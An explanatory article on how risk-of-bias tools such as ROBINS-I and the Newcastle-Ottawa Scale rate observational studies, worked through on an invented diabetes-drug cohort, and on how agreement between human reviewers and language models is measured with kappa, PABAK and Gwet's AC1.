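# Can language models reliably apply risk-of-bias tools to observational studies?

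## What is a risk-of-bias tool, and how does it turn a paper into a rating?

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a method fixed in advance. Doctors, guideline panels and health agencies rely on these reviews because single studies often disagree. Combining studies helps only if reviewers know which to trust, so they judge each study's risk of bias, which is the chance that its design, conduct or analysis has pushed its result systematically away from the truth. A larger sample reduces random error but not bias, so a study of a million people with a flawed design can give a precise but wrong answer.

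A risk-of-bias tool is a questionnaire for judging a study's risk of bias. Reviewers read the paper, answer set questions about how the researchers ran the study, and use the tool's rules to turn the answers into a rating. The work is slow and takes training, and review teams commonly have two people do it independently and then settle their differences. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can make these judgements as human reviewers do.

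Much of the difficulty in rating risk of bias comes from observational studies, in which researchers record who had an exposure, such as a drug or a pollutant, but do not assign it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance. Judging an observational study takes more knowledge of the medical question, and the easiest way to see why is to apply the tools to one study.

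### An invented cohort study

Suppose a research team wants to know whether velotrine, an invented new pill for type 2 diabetes, prevents heart failure. The team uses a health insurer's files to find 20,000 adults with diabetes who had never been hospitalized for heart failure before starting either velotrine (8,000 people) or an older pill (12,000 people). It follows each person for three years from the first prescription, which makes this a cohort study, and counts hospital admissions for heart failure. There are 240 in the velotrine group (3%) and 600 in the older-pill group (5%), so the risk with velotrine is 0.60 times the risk with the older pill. Adjusting for age, sex and previous heart attack changes this risk ratio to 0.70, and the team publishes a paper reporting a 30% lower risk with velotrine. The insurer's files contain no laboratory results, so the team has no information on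 kidney function.

### How such a study can go wrong

Confounding is the distortion that arises when a third factor influences both who is exposed and who has the outcome. Suppose doctors hold velotrine back from patients with weak kidneys, so that 10% of the velotrine group and 30% of the older-pill group have weak kidneys. Suppose also that 12% of people with weak kidneys and 2% of everyone else go into hospital with heart failure within three years, whichever pill they take. Velotrine then has no effect on admissions. Yet the velotrine group has 240 admissions among 8,000 people, or 3% (96 among the 800 with weak kidneys and 144 among the other 7,200). The older-pill group has 600 among 12,000, or 5% (432 among the 3,600 with weak kidneys and 168 among the other 8,400). These are the study's numbers, and they make velotrine appear to cut heart failure admissions by 40%.

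*Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024) is a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care. It lists common confounders: severity of existing disease, other illnesses, use of health care, doctors' prescribing habits, body fat and socio-economic status. Whether a factor on the list confounds a given study depends on the setting. Income can confound a study comparing two drugs where patients pay for their medicines, but may not where everyone has free access to both.

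Selection bias arises when people, or parts of their follow-up time, are left out of the comparison for reasons connected with both the exposure and the outcome. If the velotrine team had compared everyone already taking either pill on a given day, it would have missed the patients who started one, were soon hospitalized and stopped. In a real example from the handbook chapter, several studies of folate supplements in pregnancy looked only at babies born alive. Folate makes a live birth more likely, and a neural tube defect (a malformation of the brain or spine) makes one less likely, so this restriction distorted the comparison.

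Misclassification means putting people in the wrong exposure group or recording the wrong outcome for them. Errors in recording exposure that are unrelated to the outcome usually blur the difference between the groups and pull the estimate towards no effect. Errors related to the outcome are more worrying. For example, people with a disease may search their memory for a possible cause harder than healthy people do.

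Missing data cause bias when the reason they are missing is related to the outcome. If velotrine patients in failing health tended to change insurer, their later admissions would be missing from the records and the drug would look better than it is. Selective reporting causes bias when researchers choose which results to publish based on what the results show. The velotrine team could have counted admissions at one, two and three years, tried five sets of adjustment variables for each, and published only the most striking of the fifteen results. Many observational studies have no written protocol, so readers often cannot tell whether this happened.

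### ROBINS-I: the preparation

Sterne, Hernán and colleagues (2016) introduced *ROBINS-I* (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions), the tool that Cochrane recommends for studies like the velotrine cohort. Such studies compare treatments without allocating them by chance. According to *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies*, ROBINS-I is one of the most common tools for assessing their risk of bias.

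Before reading any papers, the review team lists the important confounders for its question in the review's protocol. It draws on specialists, earlier literature and, if it can, the doctors who choose between the treatments, since they know what influences the choice. A team reviewing velotrine might list age, severity of diabetes, kidney function, previous heart disease and smoking. Without this list, a reviewer would have nothing to compare a paper's adjustment variables against. Under the 2016 version, the team also lists co-interventions, which are other treatments that patients tend to receive alongside the drug and that affect the outcome, such as blood pressure tablets.

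For each study, reviewers then describe its "target trial", the hypothetical randomised trial that the study is meant to imitate. The trial need not be feasible or ethical, and Sterne and colleagues give the example of assigning people to start smoking. For the velotrine cohort, the target trial would take adults with type 2 diabetes and no history of admission for heart failure, randomly assign each person to one of the two pills, and count admissions over three years. Bias is a systematic difference between the study's result and the result this trial would be expected to give.

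Under this definition, a study confined to people with no other illness may be of little use to a doctor whose patients have several, but that does not make its result biased for the people studied. Describing the trial a study is meant to imitate also exposes vague questions. The tool's detailed guidance, *Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions (ROBINS-I)* (Sterne, Higgins and colleagues, 2016), notes that confounding is harder to assess for the effect of obesity on death than for the effect of a particular weight-loss programme, because no one can say what a trial of "obesity" would assign people to. Limiting a study to people who could plausibly have entered the trial can also exclude most of the data. In the same guidance, one comparison of two blood-pressure drugs went from 1.6 million people to 15,540 this way.

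Reviewers also decide whether to assess the effect of starting a treatment, whatever happens later, or the effect of starting it and keeping to it. In the velotrine example, they choose the effect of starting. Finally, they choose which result to rate. Reviewers apply ROBINS-I to one result at a time rather than to a whole paper, so the unadjusted 0.60 and the adjusted 0.70 could receive different ratings.

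### ROBINS-I: questions, domains and ratings

The 2016 tool has seven domains, each a source of bias that reviewers rate separately. Confounding and selection of participants concern what happens before treatment begins, and classification of interventions concerns the moment it begins. The last four domains concern what happens afterwards: deviations from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selection of the reported result. Proper randomisation protects a trial against biases that arise before treatment starts but not against later ones, so an assessment of an observational study resembles that of a trial only in the last four domains.

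Reviewers rate each domain with the help of signalling questions, which are narrow questions about the study. The possible answers are yes, probably yes, probably no, no, and no information. Reviewers answer "yes" when the paper contains firm evidence and "probably yes" when they have made a judgement, but both count the same way towards the rating. They add a line of support for each answer, quoting the paper where possible.

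*Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I*, a research protocol, reproduces some of the confounding questions, which run roughly as follows for velotrine. Is there potential for confounding? Yes, as in nearly every such study. Did the analysis split each person's follow-up time according to the pill they were taking? No, so the reviewers can skip the questions about people who switch. Did the researchers use a suitable method that controlled for all the important confounders? No, because they controlled for age and previous heart attack, which covers part of heart disease, but not for kidney function, smoking or severity of diabetes, which are also on the reviewers' list.

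The reviewers use the answers to choose one of four ratings. Low risk means that the study is comparable to a well-performed randomised trial in that domain. Moderate risk means that it is sound for a non-randomised study but not comparable to such a trial. Serious risk means that it has important problems, and critical risk means that it is too problematic to give any useful evidence. A fifth option, "no information", is for papers that report too little to judge. The ratings concern bias large enough to matter, so a high risk of a tiny distortion does not justify a serious rating.

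On the ROBINS-I scale, "moderate" is close to the best rating an observational study can get, though it sounds like a middling one. Moore, Dwan and Flemyng (2023), in *ROBINS-I tool Resources and reporting guidance*, tell Cochrane's review teams that they are unlikely to find any study at low risk of bias.

A reasonable pair of reviewers might fill in the form for velotrine like this:

| Domain | What the reviewers find | Rating |
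|---|---|---|
| Confounding | No adjustment for kidney function, smoking or severity of diabetes | Serious |
| Selection of participants | Follow-up starts at the first prescription for everyone | Low |
| Classification of interventions | Pharmacy records, made before any admission | Low |
| Deviations from intended interventions | The question is about starting a pill, so later switching in ordinary care is no concern | Low |
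| Missing data | 2% left the insurer, in similar proportions from both groups | Low |
| Measurement of the outcome | Hospital doctors knew which pill patients took, and diagnosing heart failure takes some judgement | Moderate |
| Selection of the reported result | No public analysis plan, but methods and results match | Moderate |
| Overall | | Serious |

The overall rating is that of the worst domain, even though four of the seven domains here are at low risk. Reviewers are supposed to use "serious" for the same degree of threat to the result in every domain, and low risk in other domains doesn't remove that threat. In the example above, perfect pharmacy records and complete follow-up still leave 10% of one group and 30% of the other with weak kidneys, so the false 40% reduction remains. In the handbook chapter, Sterne and colleagues allow departures from the rule only towards a more severe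 rating. Several moderate domains may add up to a serious rating overall, and several serious ones to a critical rating, but low ratings elsewhere never lower the overall rating. A reviewer who thinks that the questions have produced too severe a rating for a domain should override the rating for that domain and give a written reason.

The tool also has an optional box for the likely direction of the bias. Reviewers could fill it in for the velotrine study. Doctors gave velotrine to people with healthier kidneys, so the omission favours the drug. Reviewers should leave the box blank when they have no clear reason to choose a direction.

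The 2016 paper recommends excluding results at critical risk of bias from any pooled analysis and treating those at serious risk with caution. The velotrine result could therefore still enter a review, with a warning.

### What version 2 changed

The ROBINS-I development group (2024) launched a second version of the tool on 22 November 2024 and said that refinements were likely. On 30 November 2025, the tool's site, *Welcome to the website for the ROBINS-I tool*, announced "a revised draft of a revised version". The 2024 release kept all seven domains, but the form dated 20 November 2025 has six, which matters to anyone comparing ratings.

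The removed domain is deviations from intended interventions. Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* that such deviations matter only when the analysis estimates the effect of keeping to a treatment, and that the bias is then a kind of confounding, because the factors that make people stop or switch treatment also affect their outcomes. The confounding domain therefore now has two variants, one for the effect of starting a treatment and one for the effect of keeping to it. The velotrine study falls under the first.

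The largest change in 2024 was the addition of algorithms. In the 2016 version, reviewers compared their answers with written criteria and chose a rating. Now a flow chart for each domain turns the answers into a proposed rating, which reviewers may override if they justify it. To make this work, the developers split some answers into a weak and a strong form. For example, when asked whether the researchers controlled for all the important confounders, a reviewer can answer "no, but the uncontrolled confounding was probably not substantial" or "no, and it probably was". The weak form is appropriate when the uncontrolled confounder is closely related to one the researchers adjusted for.

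The velotrine study adjusted for age, and kidneys weaken with age. That is probably not enough for a weak no, since doctors look at kidney tests when they choose the pill and two 70-year-olds can have very different results. But a reviewer has to decide without help from the flow chart, so the algorithms have moved the judgement from choosing the rating to choosing the answer.

A short triage section now also lets reviewers stop early. If the researchers did not try to control for confounding and the potential for it is large, the result is at critical risk of bias and the assessment ends. The unadjusted 0.60 might be rated at critical risk here, while the adjusted 0.70 goes on to the full assessment. The developers also dropped the advance list of co-interventions, rebuilt the missing-data questions, and added a question on whether the result follows an analysis plan written in advance.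 The best rating for confounding is now "low risk of bias (except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding)", because nobody can rule out such confounding in an observational study.

Cochrane's *Version 2 of the ROBINS-I tool to assess risk of bias* (2025) identifies bias due to immortal time as a gap in the 2016 version. Immortal time is a period of follow-up in which the outcome cannot happen because of how the researchers defined the groups. Suppose the team had defined velotrine users as people who filled twelve monthly prescriptions, and had started follow-up at the first. Anyone who went into hospital in month three and stopped the pill would be left out of the velotrine group, so the group would look healthier in its first year even if the drug had no effect. Version 2 includes questions about immortal time in two domains.

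The 2024 edition of the Cochrane Handbook still describes the seven-domain version of ROBINS-I. Ratings on the 2016 and 2025 forms measure somewhat different things, so a study of how well people or models use ROBINS-I needs to name the version.

### The same cohort on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale

Many reviewers use an older and much shorter instrument, the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute (OHRI) publishes it as the *Newcastle-Ottawa Quality Assessment Scale*, with one form for cohort studies and another for case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. The cohort form has eight items, seven worth up to one star and one worth up to two, so a study can earn at most nine stars.

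| Item | The velotrine study | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed group represents users in the community | Ordinary insured patients | 1 |
| Unexposed group comes from the same community | Same insurer | 1 |
| Source of information on exposure | Pharmacy records | 1 |
| Outcome absent at the start | No earlier admission for heart failure | 1 |
| Comparability of the groups | Adjusted for age, sex and previous heart attack | 1 or 2 |
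| Assessment of the outcome | Linked hospital records | 1 |
| Follow-up long enough | Three years | 1 |
| Follow-up complete enough | 2% lost | 1 |
| Total | | 8 or 9 |

The velotrine study got a serious rating on ROBINS-I because it did not adjust for kidney function and other confounders, a flaw that can explain its entire result. On this form, that flaw can lose the study stars only in the comparability row. The row gives one star if the researchers controlled for the most important factor, which the review team writes into a blank, and a second star if they controlled for "any additional factor". If the team writes "age", the study gets both stars and scores nine out of nine. If the team writes "kidney function", the study loses the first star but keeps the second, because the researchers adjusted for other factors, and it scores eight.

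Reviewers who follow the scale's instructions closely will not catch it either. The coding manual that accompanies one review team's copy of the *Newcastle-Ottawa Quality Assessment Scale* tells raters to treat the groups as comparable on each variable in the adjustment, but does not ask them to look for variables that the researchers left out. That team had filled the blank with age, sex and marital status. Under the manual, a study gets no credit for merely stating that its groups did not differ significantly.

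The two instruments also combine their parts differently. On the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, reviewers add up stars, so good records and long follow-up can make up for poor comparability. With ROBINS-I, they take the worst domain rating as the overall rating, so strength in one domain can't offset weakness in another. The 2016 paper notes that some items on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, such as the star for a representative exposed group, concern external validity (how far the result applies to other people) rather than internal validity (whether the result is right for the people in the study). Sterne and colleagues also complained that the scale lacked a comprehensive manual, which left users free to interpret the instructions differently.

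*Efficacy and safety of pulsed field ablation and very high-power short-duration ablation*, a 2026 meta-analysis of two heart procedures, rated the same 11 observational studies with the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale and ROBINS-I, and the results differed. On the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, the reviewers rated ten studies high quality, with eight or nine stars each, and one medium, with six. On ROBINS-I, they rated four studies at high risk of bias and seven at moderate risk. (ROBINS-I has no "high" rating, so they presumably meant "serious.") Only one study was not rated high quality on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, so at least three of the four high-risk studies must have been. The reviewers expected some divergence because, in their view, the scale deals mainly with reporting and design, and ROBINS-I mainly with the validity of the estimate. Eleven studies on one topic cannot show how common such disagreement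 is, but it is unsurprising given how each instrument calculates its overall rating.

People still use the Newcastle-Ottawa scale partly because it can always be completed. The 2026 review *Cytoflavin's neuroprotective effect in acute ischemic stroke* chose it over ROBINS-I because several of the included studies, some of them from Russian-language clinical journals, did not report in enough detail how they had measured and adjusted for confounders. The reviewers acknowledged this as a limitation. But missing detail about confounders is itself a reason to doubt a study. A ROBINS-I reviewer could record that doubt by answering "no information", whereas the Newcastle-Ottawa scale has few places to record it.

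### Instruments for trials and for exposures

RoB 2 is Cochrane's tool for randomised trials. Like ROBINS-I, it uses signalling questions and algorithms to rate one result at a time, but it has five domains. They cover how the researchers randomised people, whether treatment departed from what they intended, how much outcome data is missing, how they measured the outcome, and whether they picked the published result from several. The ratings are low risk, some concerns and high risk. There is no confounding domain. If the velotrine team had allocated the pills by chance, weak kidneys and every other factor, including those nobody had thought of, would have been about equally common in both groups. Reviewers need only check that the allocation was properly random and that nobody could foresee it. A person or a model can therefore do well on RoB 2 without judging whether researchers adjusted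 for the right things.

ROBINS-I is for interventions, which somebody could in principle assign. A related tool, ROBINS-E, covers exposures such as air pollution, diet or chemicals at work. Cochrane's *Spotlight On Bias* (2025) highlighted its publication. ROBINS-E also has seven domains, including confounding and measurement of the exposure. A person's exposure is often much harder to establish than whether they were prescribed a drug.

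Researchers led from the University of California, San Francisco, developed the Navigation Guide by adapting the methods of clinical reviews to environmental health questions about toxic substances. Reviewers rate each study on domains including confounding, exposure assessment and the financial interests of the people behind the study. They rate the risk of bias in each domain as low, probably low, probably high or high.

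### What a model receives and what it returns

To test a language model on one of these tools, a researcher gives it a prompt, which is text containing a study and some instructions. Prompts vary from test to test, and the differences can change the result.

The model receives the study either as full text or as selected passages. Full text usually means the contents of a PDF, which may arrive with scrambled tables and without the supplementary files in which researchers often put their adjustment models. Passages are shorter and cheaper to process, but a person or a search program must first pick out the parts that seem relevant to each domain. This is risky for confounding, because the assessment often depends on what the researchers left out. No passage about adjustment in the velotrine paper, for example, will contain the words "kidney function". Human reviewers may have more information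 than even the full text provides. The developers of version 2 want an assessment to use as much information as possible, and their form has tick boxes for protocols, registry records, regulatory documents and letters from the investigators.

The instructions given to the model also vary in detail. Some researchers only name the tool and rely on what the model learned about it in training. Others paste in every signalling question with its explanation, and the 2025 ROBINS-I form is 50 pages long. Human reviewers also use information that isn't in the tool. The review team provides the list of confounders, the effect of interest and the numerical result to rate, and a model has these only if the researcher supplies them.

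The last part of the prompt specifies the output format, typically a rating, a short reason and a supporting quotation for each domain. The researcher can have the model rate the whole study at once or one domain at a time. Alternatively, the model can answer only the signalling questions and an ordinary computer program can work out the ratings, since version 2's flow charts and the worst-domain rule are simple enough to code. The researcher then compares the ratings with those of human reviewers, and may run the same prompt again to see whether the ratings change.

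For the velotrine paper, a model might rate confounding "moderate" because the researchers adjusted for age, sex and previous heart attack, and support this with an accurate quotation from the methods section. Or it might use the same quotation but rate confounding "serious" because kidney function is missing. Someone who checked only whether the quotations were genuine would accept both ratings. Choosing between them requires knowing how doctors prescribe diabetes pills. That information isn't in the paper, so the model has to get it from its training or from a list of confounders in the prompt.

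## What counts as reliable, and how well do trained people agree?

When researchers call a language model reliable at rating risk of bias, they could mean its consistency, agreement, or correctness. Consistency is how often the model gives the same rating when rerun on the same paper. Agreement is how often its rating matches the reference standard, the human ratings used to score it. Correctness is whether the rating is right about the bias in the study.

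If a model rates confounding in the velotrine paper "moderate" in all ten runs, it is perfectly consistent. If the two reviewers who supplied the reference standard also overlooked kidney function and wrote "moderate", the model agrees with them perfectly too. The rating is still wrong, because in this invented study weak kidneys account for the whole difference between the groups. In a real study nobody knows exactly how large the bias is, so researchers usually measure agreement and hope that it indicates correctness.

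Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that people use "validity" when comparing a rater with a gold standard and "reliability" when comparing one rater with another. Human risk-of-bias ratings are not a gold standard, so a model's reported "accuracy" against them is a measure of agreement.

Even trained people can rate papers consistently over time and still disagree with each other. In *Inter-rater and test–retest reliability of quality assessments by novice student raters*, Oremus, Oremus and colleagues trained ten students and had them work in pairs to score papers on memory problems after electroconvulsive therapy. Two months later, each student scored half of their papers again. The researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between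 papers, with 1 being perfect. On the Newcastle-Ottawa form for cohort studies, the ICC was 0.62 between a student's first and second scores but −0.19 between the two students in a pair. The samples were small, and the second figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.67 to 0.35. Still, the students seem to have had fairly stable habits that their partners did not share. A model could likewise give the same ratings each time and still disagree with other raters.

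### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose a human team and a model each rate confounding in 100 observational studies, and a researcher sorts every rating into "serious" or "not serious". The invented results look like this:

| | Model: serious | Model: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: serious | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Human: not serious | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of studies that the model and the humans rated the same, (78 + 3) / 100, or 81%. The 12 studies in the top row that the model did not flag are lenient errors, because it rated them as sounder than the humans did. The 7 studies in the bottom row that it did flag are conservative errors. The model's sensitivity to high risk is the share of studies rated serious by the humans that it also flagged, 78 out of 90, or 87%.

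These figures sound good until one notices that the humans rated 90 of the 100 studies serious. A program that printed "serious" every time without opening a paper would agree with them on 90. Researchers therefore correct for the agreement they would expect by chance, and the three usual corrections have the same form:

corrected agreement = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. A result of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative result is worse than chance. The corrections differ only in how they calculate C. In the table below, h is the share of studies the humans rated serious (0.90), m is the share the model rated serious (0.85), and q is the average of the two (0.875).

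| Measure | C, with two possible ratings | C in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | hm + (1 − h)(1 − m) | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2q(1 − q) | 0.22 | 0.76 |

So the same 100 studies give 81%, 0.14, 0.62 or 0.76, depending on the measure.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement by assuming that two raters assign ratings at random, each at their usual rate. Both would say "serious" 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and "not serious" 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 78%. The human team and the model agreed 81% of the time, which is 3 of the 22 points possible above chance. PABAK sets chance agreement at 50%, as if both ratings were equally common. Its formula then simplifies to 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement, so PABAK adds no information beyond percent agreement.

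Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some of the studies, and that few ratings can be guesses if nearly all of them are the same. Its C is therefore highest, at 0.5, when the ratings split evenly, and falls towards 0 as one rating becomes more common. Cohen's C rises towards 1 instead, so the two measures differ widely when one rating dominates and hardly at all when the ratings are balanced. For example, if both sides had agreed that 41 studies were serious and 40 were not, with 10 lenient errors and 9 conservative ones, agreement would again be 81% and all three measures would be 0.62.

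AC1 can make a model look much more reliable than it is. Many statisticians prefer it because kappa can fall sharply when most ratings are in one category, which they call a paradox. But the program that always prints "serious" gets a kappa of 0, a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89, so it scores higher on AC1 than the model that read the papers. Shankar and Bangdiwala give a similar case, in which two raters agree on 90 positives, disagree on the other 10 cases and never agree on a negative. AC1 is 0.89 and kappa is −0.05.

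Kappa also has a weakness in such samples. In the worked table, the humans rated only ten studies as sounder, and the model recognised three of them. Ten is too few to show whether the model can tell sound studies from unsound ones, but you can't tell from the kappa of 0.14 that the sample was the problem. Lopsided tables will be common in this field because reviewers using ROBINS-I seldom give an observational study the best rating. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the paradox begins to appear once one category holds more than about 60% of the cases.

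ROBINS-I has four ratings (five with "no information"), and the formulas extend to any number k. Kappa's C becomes the sum, over all the ratings, of the human's rate times the model's rate. PABAK's becomes 1/k, and AC1's becomes the sum of q(1 − q) over the ratings, divided by k − 1. All of these count a near miss and a wild miss alike. Weighted kappa does not:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

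Weighted kappa weights each pair of ratings by how far apart they are. With linear weights, "moderate" against "serious" counts 1/3, "low" against "serious" counts 2/3 and "low" against "critical" counts 1. With quadratic weights these become 1/9, 4/9 and 1. The researcher multiplies the share of studies in each cell of the table by its weight and adds up the results, then does the same with the shares expected by chance. A model that is one step off on 20 of 100 studies has an observed linear disagreement of 0.067, compared with 0.20 if it is three steps off on each of them. When the scale has only two possible ratings, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa.

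The weights depend on assumptions about the order and spacing of the categories. "No information" has no natural place in the order, and some steps matter more than others in practice. Confusing "serious" with "critical" matters more than confusing "low" with "moderate", because it can decide whether a result enters the pooled analysis.

Papers often describe these numbers in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn against using these words for AC1 and against comparing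 kappa values between studies except in broad terms, but many researchers do both. The model in the worked table would have "slight" agreement with the humans on kappa and "substantial" on AC1.

### Trained reviewers on ROBINS-I

Jeyaraman, Rabbani and colleagues (2020), in *Methodologically rigorous risk of bias tools for nonrandomized studies had low reliability*, recruited seven reviewers from six centres, with a median of five years' experience judging risk of bias. Two pairs rated 44 non-randomised studies with ROBINS-I, and two pairs rated another 44 with ROB-NRSE, a related tool for exposures. The researchers compared the two reviewers' ratings within each pair, then compared the ratings that different pairs settled on after discussion. The second comparison matters because published reviews report the settled ratings.

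Raters hardly agreed on the overall ratings. *Assessing the Reliability of Recently Developed Risk of Bias Tools*, a 2020 summary from the GRADE Working Group, reports an AC1 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) for ROBINS-I of 0 within pairs of raters and 0.07 between pairs. For the exposure tool, the figures were 0.11 and 0. With four possible ratings, the chance agreement used to calculate AC1 can't exceed one quarter, so an AC1 of 0 implies that two experienced people gave the same overall rating to at most about a quarter of the studies. Agreement on single domains ranged from poor to substantial.

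The study's protocol, *Inter-rater reliability and concurrent validity of ROBINS-I*, called for a specialist to list the important confounders and co-interventions for each paper, and for all reviewers to rate the same outcome. Many reviewers don't have this help, and they might do worse without such a list.

They also worked slowly, averaging 48 minutes per study with ROBINS-I and 37 minutes with the exposure tool, including the time spent reaching a consensus. At the ROBINS-I rate, this step alone takes 40 hours for a review of 50 studies. In *Risk of Bias in Systematic Reviews of Non-Randomized Studies*, two reviewers using the forerunner of ROBINS-I needed about two and a half hours per study, even after training and some practice. Researchers want to give the task to a model largely because it takes so long.

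Published reviews agree better than Jeyaraman's reviewers did. Saadi, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, looked for studies that two or more systematic reviews had separately rated with ROBINS-I. They searched reviews on five common reasons for hospital admission, such as heart failure and pneumonia, and found 171 such studies in 87 reviews. They then compared the ratings for matching outcomes:

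| Domain | Agreement | Kappa | Gwet's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | 60.5% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Selection of participants | 58.6% | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Classification of interventions | 60.5% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Deviations from intended interventions | 70.3% | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Missing data | 54.9% | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Measurement of outcomes | 55.6% | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Selection of the reported result | 64.8% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
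| Overall | 63.0% | 0.40 | 0.53 |

When two published reviews assessed the same study, they therefore gave it different overall ratings more than a third of the time. Agreement on confounding was no worse than on the other domains, and slightly better by kappa, although Saadi and colleagues report that confounding had the least agreement of any domain in the Jeyaraman study.

The published reviews may have agreed more than Jeyaraman's pairs because later review teams had read earlier teams' ratings. The samples also differed, and each published team had prepared for its own topic. Some of the disagreement between reviews may be legitimate, though, because two teams can assess the same paper against different target trials, such as one of starting velotrine and one of staying on it.

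### Does training help?

Training improved agreement a good deal, at least within the group that received it. In *Customized guidance/training improved the psychometric properties* (Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues, 2021), the seven reviewers rated the same studies again after a break of several weeks, this time with a training session and a short guide, written for the topic of the studies, with simplified rules for reaching each rating. *Reliability of Risk of Bias Assessments of Non-randomized Studies Improves* (GRADE Working Group, 2021) describes agreement on the overall ROBINS-I rating as rising from "poor" to "fair" within pairs and from "poor" to "near perfect" between pairs. With the exposure tool, agreement reached "near perfect" both within and between pairs.

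The gains were uneven. *Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*, a conference abstract from the project by Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues, reports that agreement within pairs on the classification of interventions fell from moderate to slight. With the exposure tool, agreement between pairs on confounding didn't improve. The average time per study fell from 48 to 36 minutes for ROBINS-I but rose from 37 to 41 minutes for the exposure tool.

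No comparison group rated the studies twice without training, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The GRADE summary considers this unlikely, because the reviewers' ratings before and after training correlated poorly. A bigger concern is that a guide with simple rules can bring people to the same answer whether or not the rules are good. If the rules sent nearly every study to "serious", AC1 would rise sharply without anyone becoming better at telling studies apart. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, an experiment with a different tool, similarly notes that high agreement shows a group has settled on a common standard, which may differ from the one another group reaches with the same tool.

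The reference standard in tests of language models therefore partly reflects its producers' own rules. A model that was not given those rules can lose points for breaking them.

### Trained reviewers on the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale

Hartling, Hamm and Milne (2012) ran the largest test of the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reported in *Validity and Inter-Rater Reliability Testing of Quality Assessment Instruments*. They took 131 cohort studies from eight meta-analyses and had two reviewers from a pool of sixteen score each study independently. Before scoring began, the team piloted the scale and wrote extra decision rules.

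*Testing the Newcastle Ottawa Scale showed low reliability between individual reviewers* (Hartling, Milne and colleagues, 2013) reports a kappa of 0.29 for the total score. Kappa for individual items ranged from 0.68 for the length of follow-up to −0.03 for the choice of the unexposed group and −0.06 for showing that the outcome was absent at the start. The two lowest figures may partly reflect the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because nearly all ratings are the same, since most cohorts would earn those stars. Comparability, the item that deals with confounding, reached only "slight" agreement in a conference abstract from the same project, *Reliability and validity of the Newcastle Ottawa Scale* (Hartling, Hamm and colleagues).

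The reviewers agreed most on whether follow-up was long enough. The team had asked clinical experts to set a minimum length for each review question, so the reviewers only had to compare two numbers. On other items, they struggled with the wording. They could not tell a "truly" representative group from a "somewhat" representative one, even though both answers earn the star. On comparability, they were unsure whether to give credit when researchers had tested a confounder, found it non-significant and left it out of the final model.

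Kalaycioglu, Rioux and colleagues (2023) found much better agreement in *Inter-rater reliability of risk of bias tools for non-randomized studies*. Six raters judged 30 studies of exposures with three tools: the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, the SIGN50 checklist from Scotland's national guideline network, and a short tool from the American Academy of Neurology. They judged another 30 studies, on how common diseases are, with three other tools. Every tool had an ICC above 0.60, and the Academy's tool for studies of disease frequency and SIGN50 were both above 0.80. The team credits the Academy's good results to fewer and simpler criteria.

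The gap between these results and Hartling's is smaller than it looks. The raters in the 2023 study classed each paper as low, intermediate or high risk, which hides disagreements over single stars. An ICC also counts near misses as partial agreement, and it is higher when it describes the average of several raters rather than one rater. Saadi and colleagues cite another sample of studies, in which ROBINS-I and the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale both had a kappa of 0.52. They concluded that reliability depends heavily on the studies, the topic and probably the reviewers.

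Reviewers also disagree with the people who ran the studies. Lo, Mertz and Loeb (2014), in *Newcastle-Ottawa Scale*, surveyed the researchers who ran the cohort studies in a published review of risk factors for severe influenza, using questions based on the scale. They got answers for 65 of 182 studies. The median score was 6 stars from the reviewers and 5 from the researchers, and kappa for the total score was −0.004, which means agreement was no better than chance. The two scores differed by at least two stars in 30 of the 65 studies, and the reviewers gave the higher score in 27 of those.

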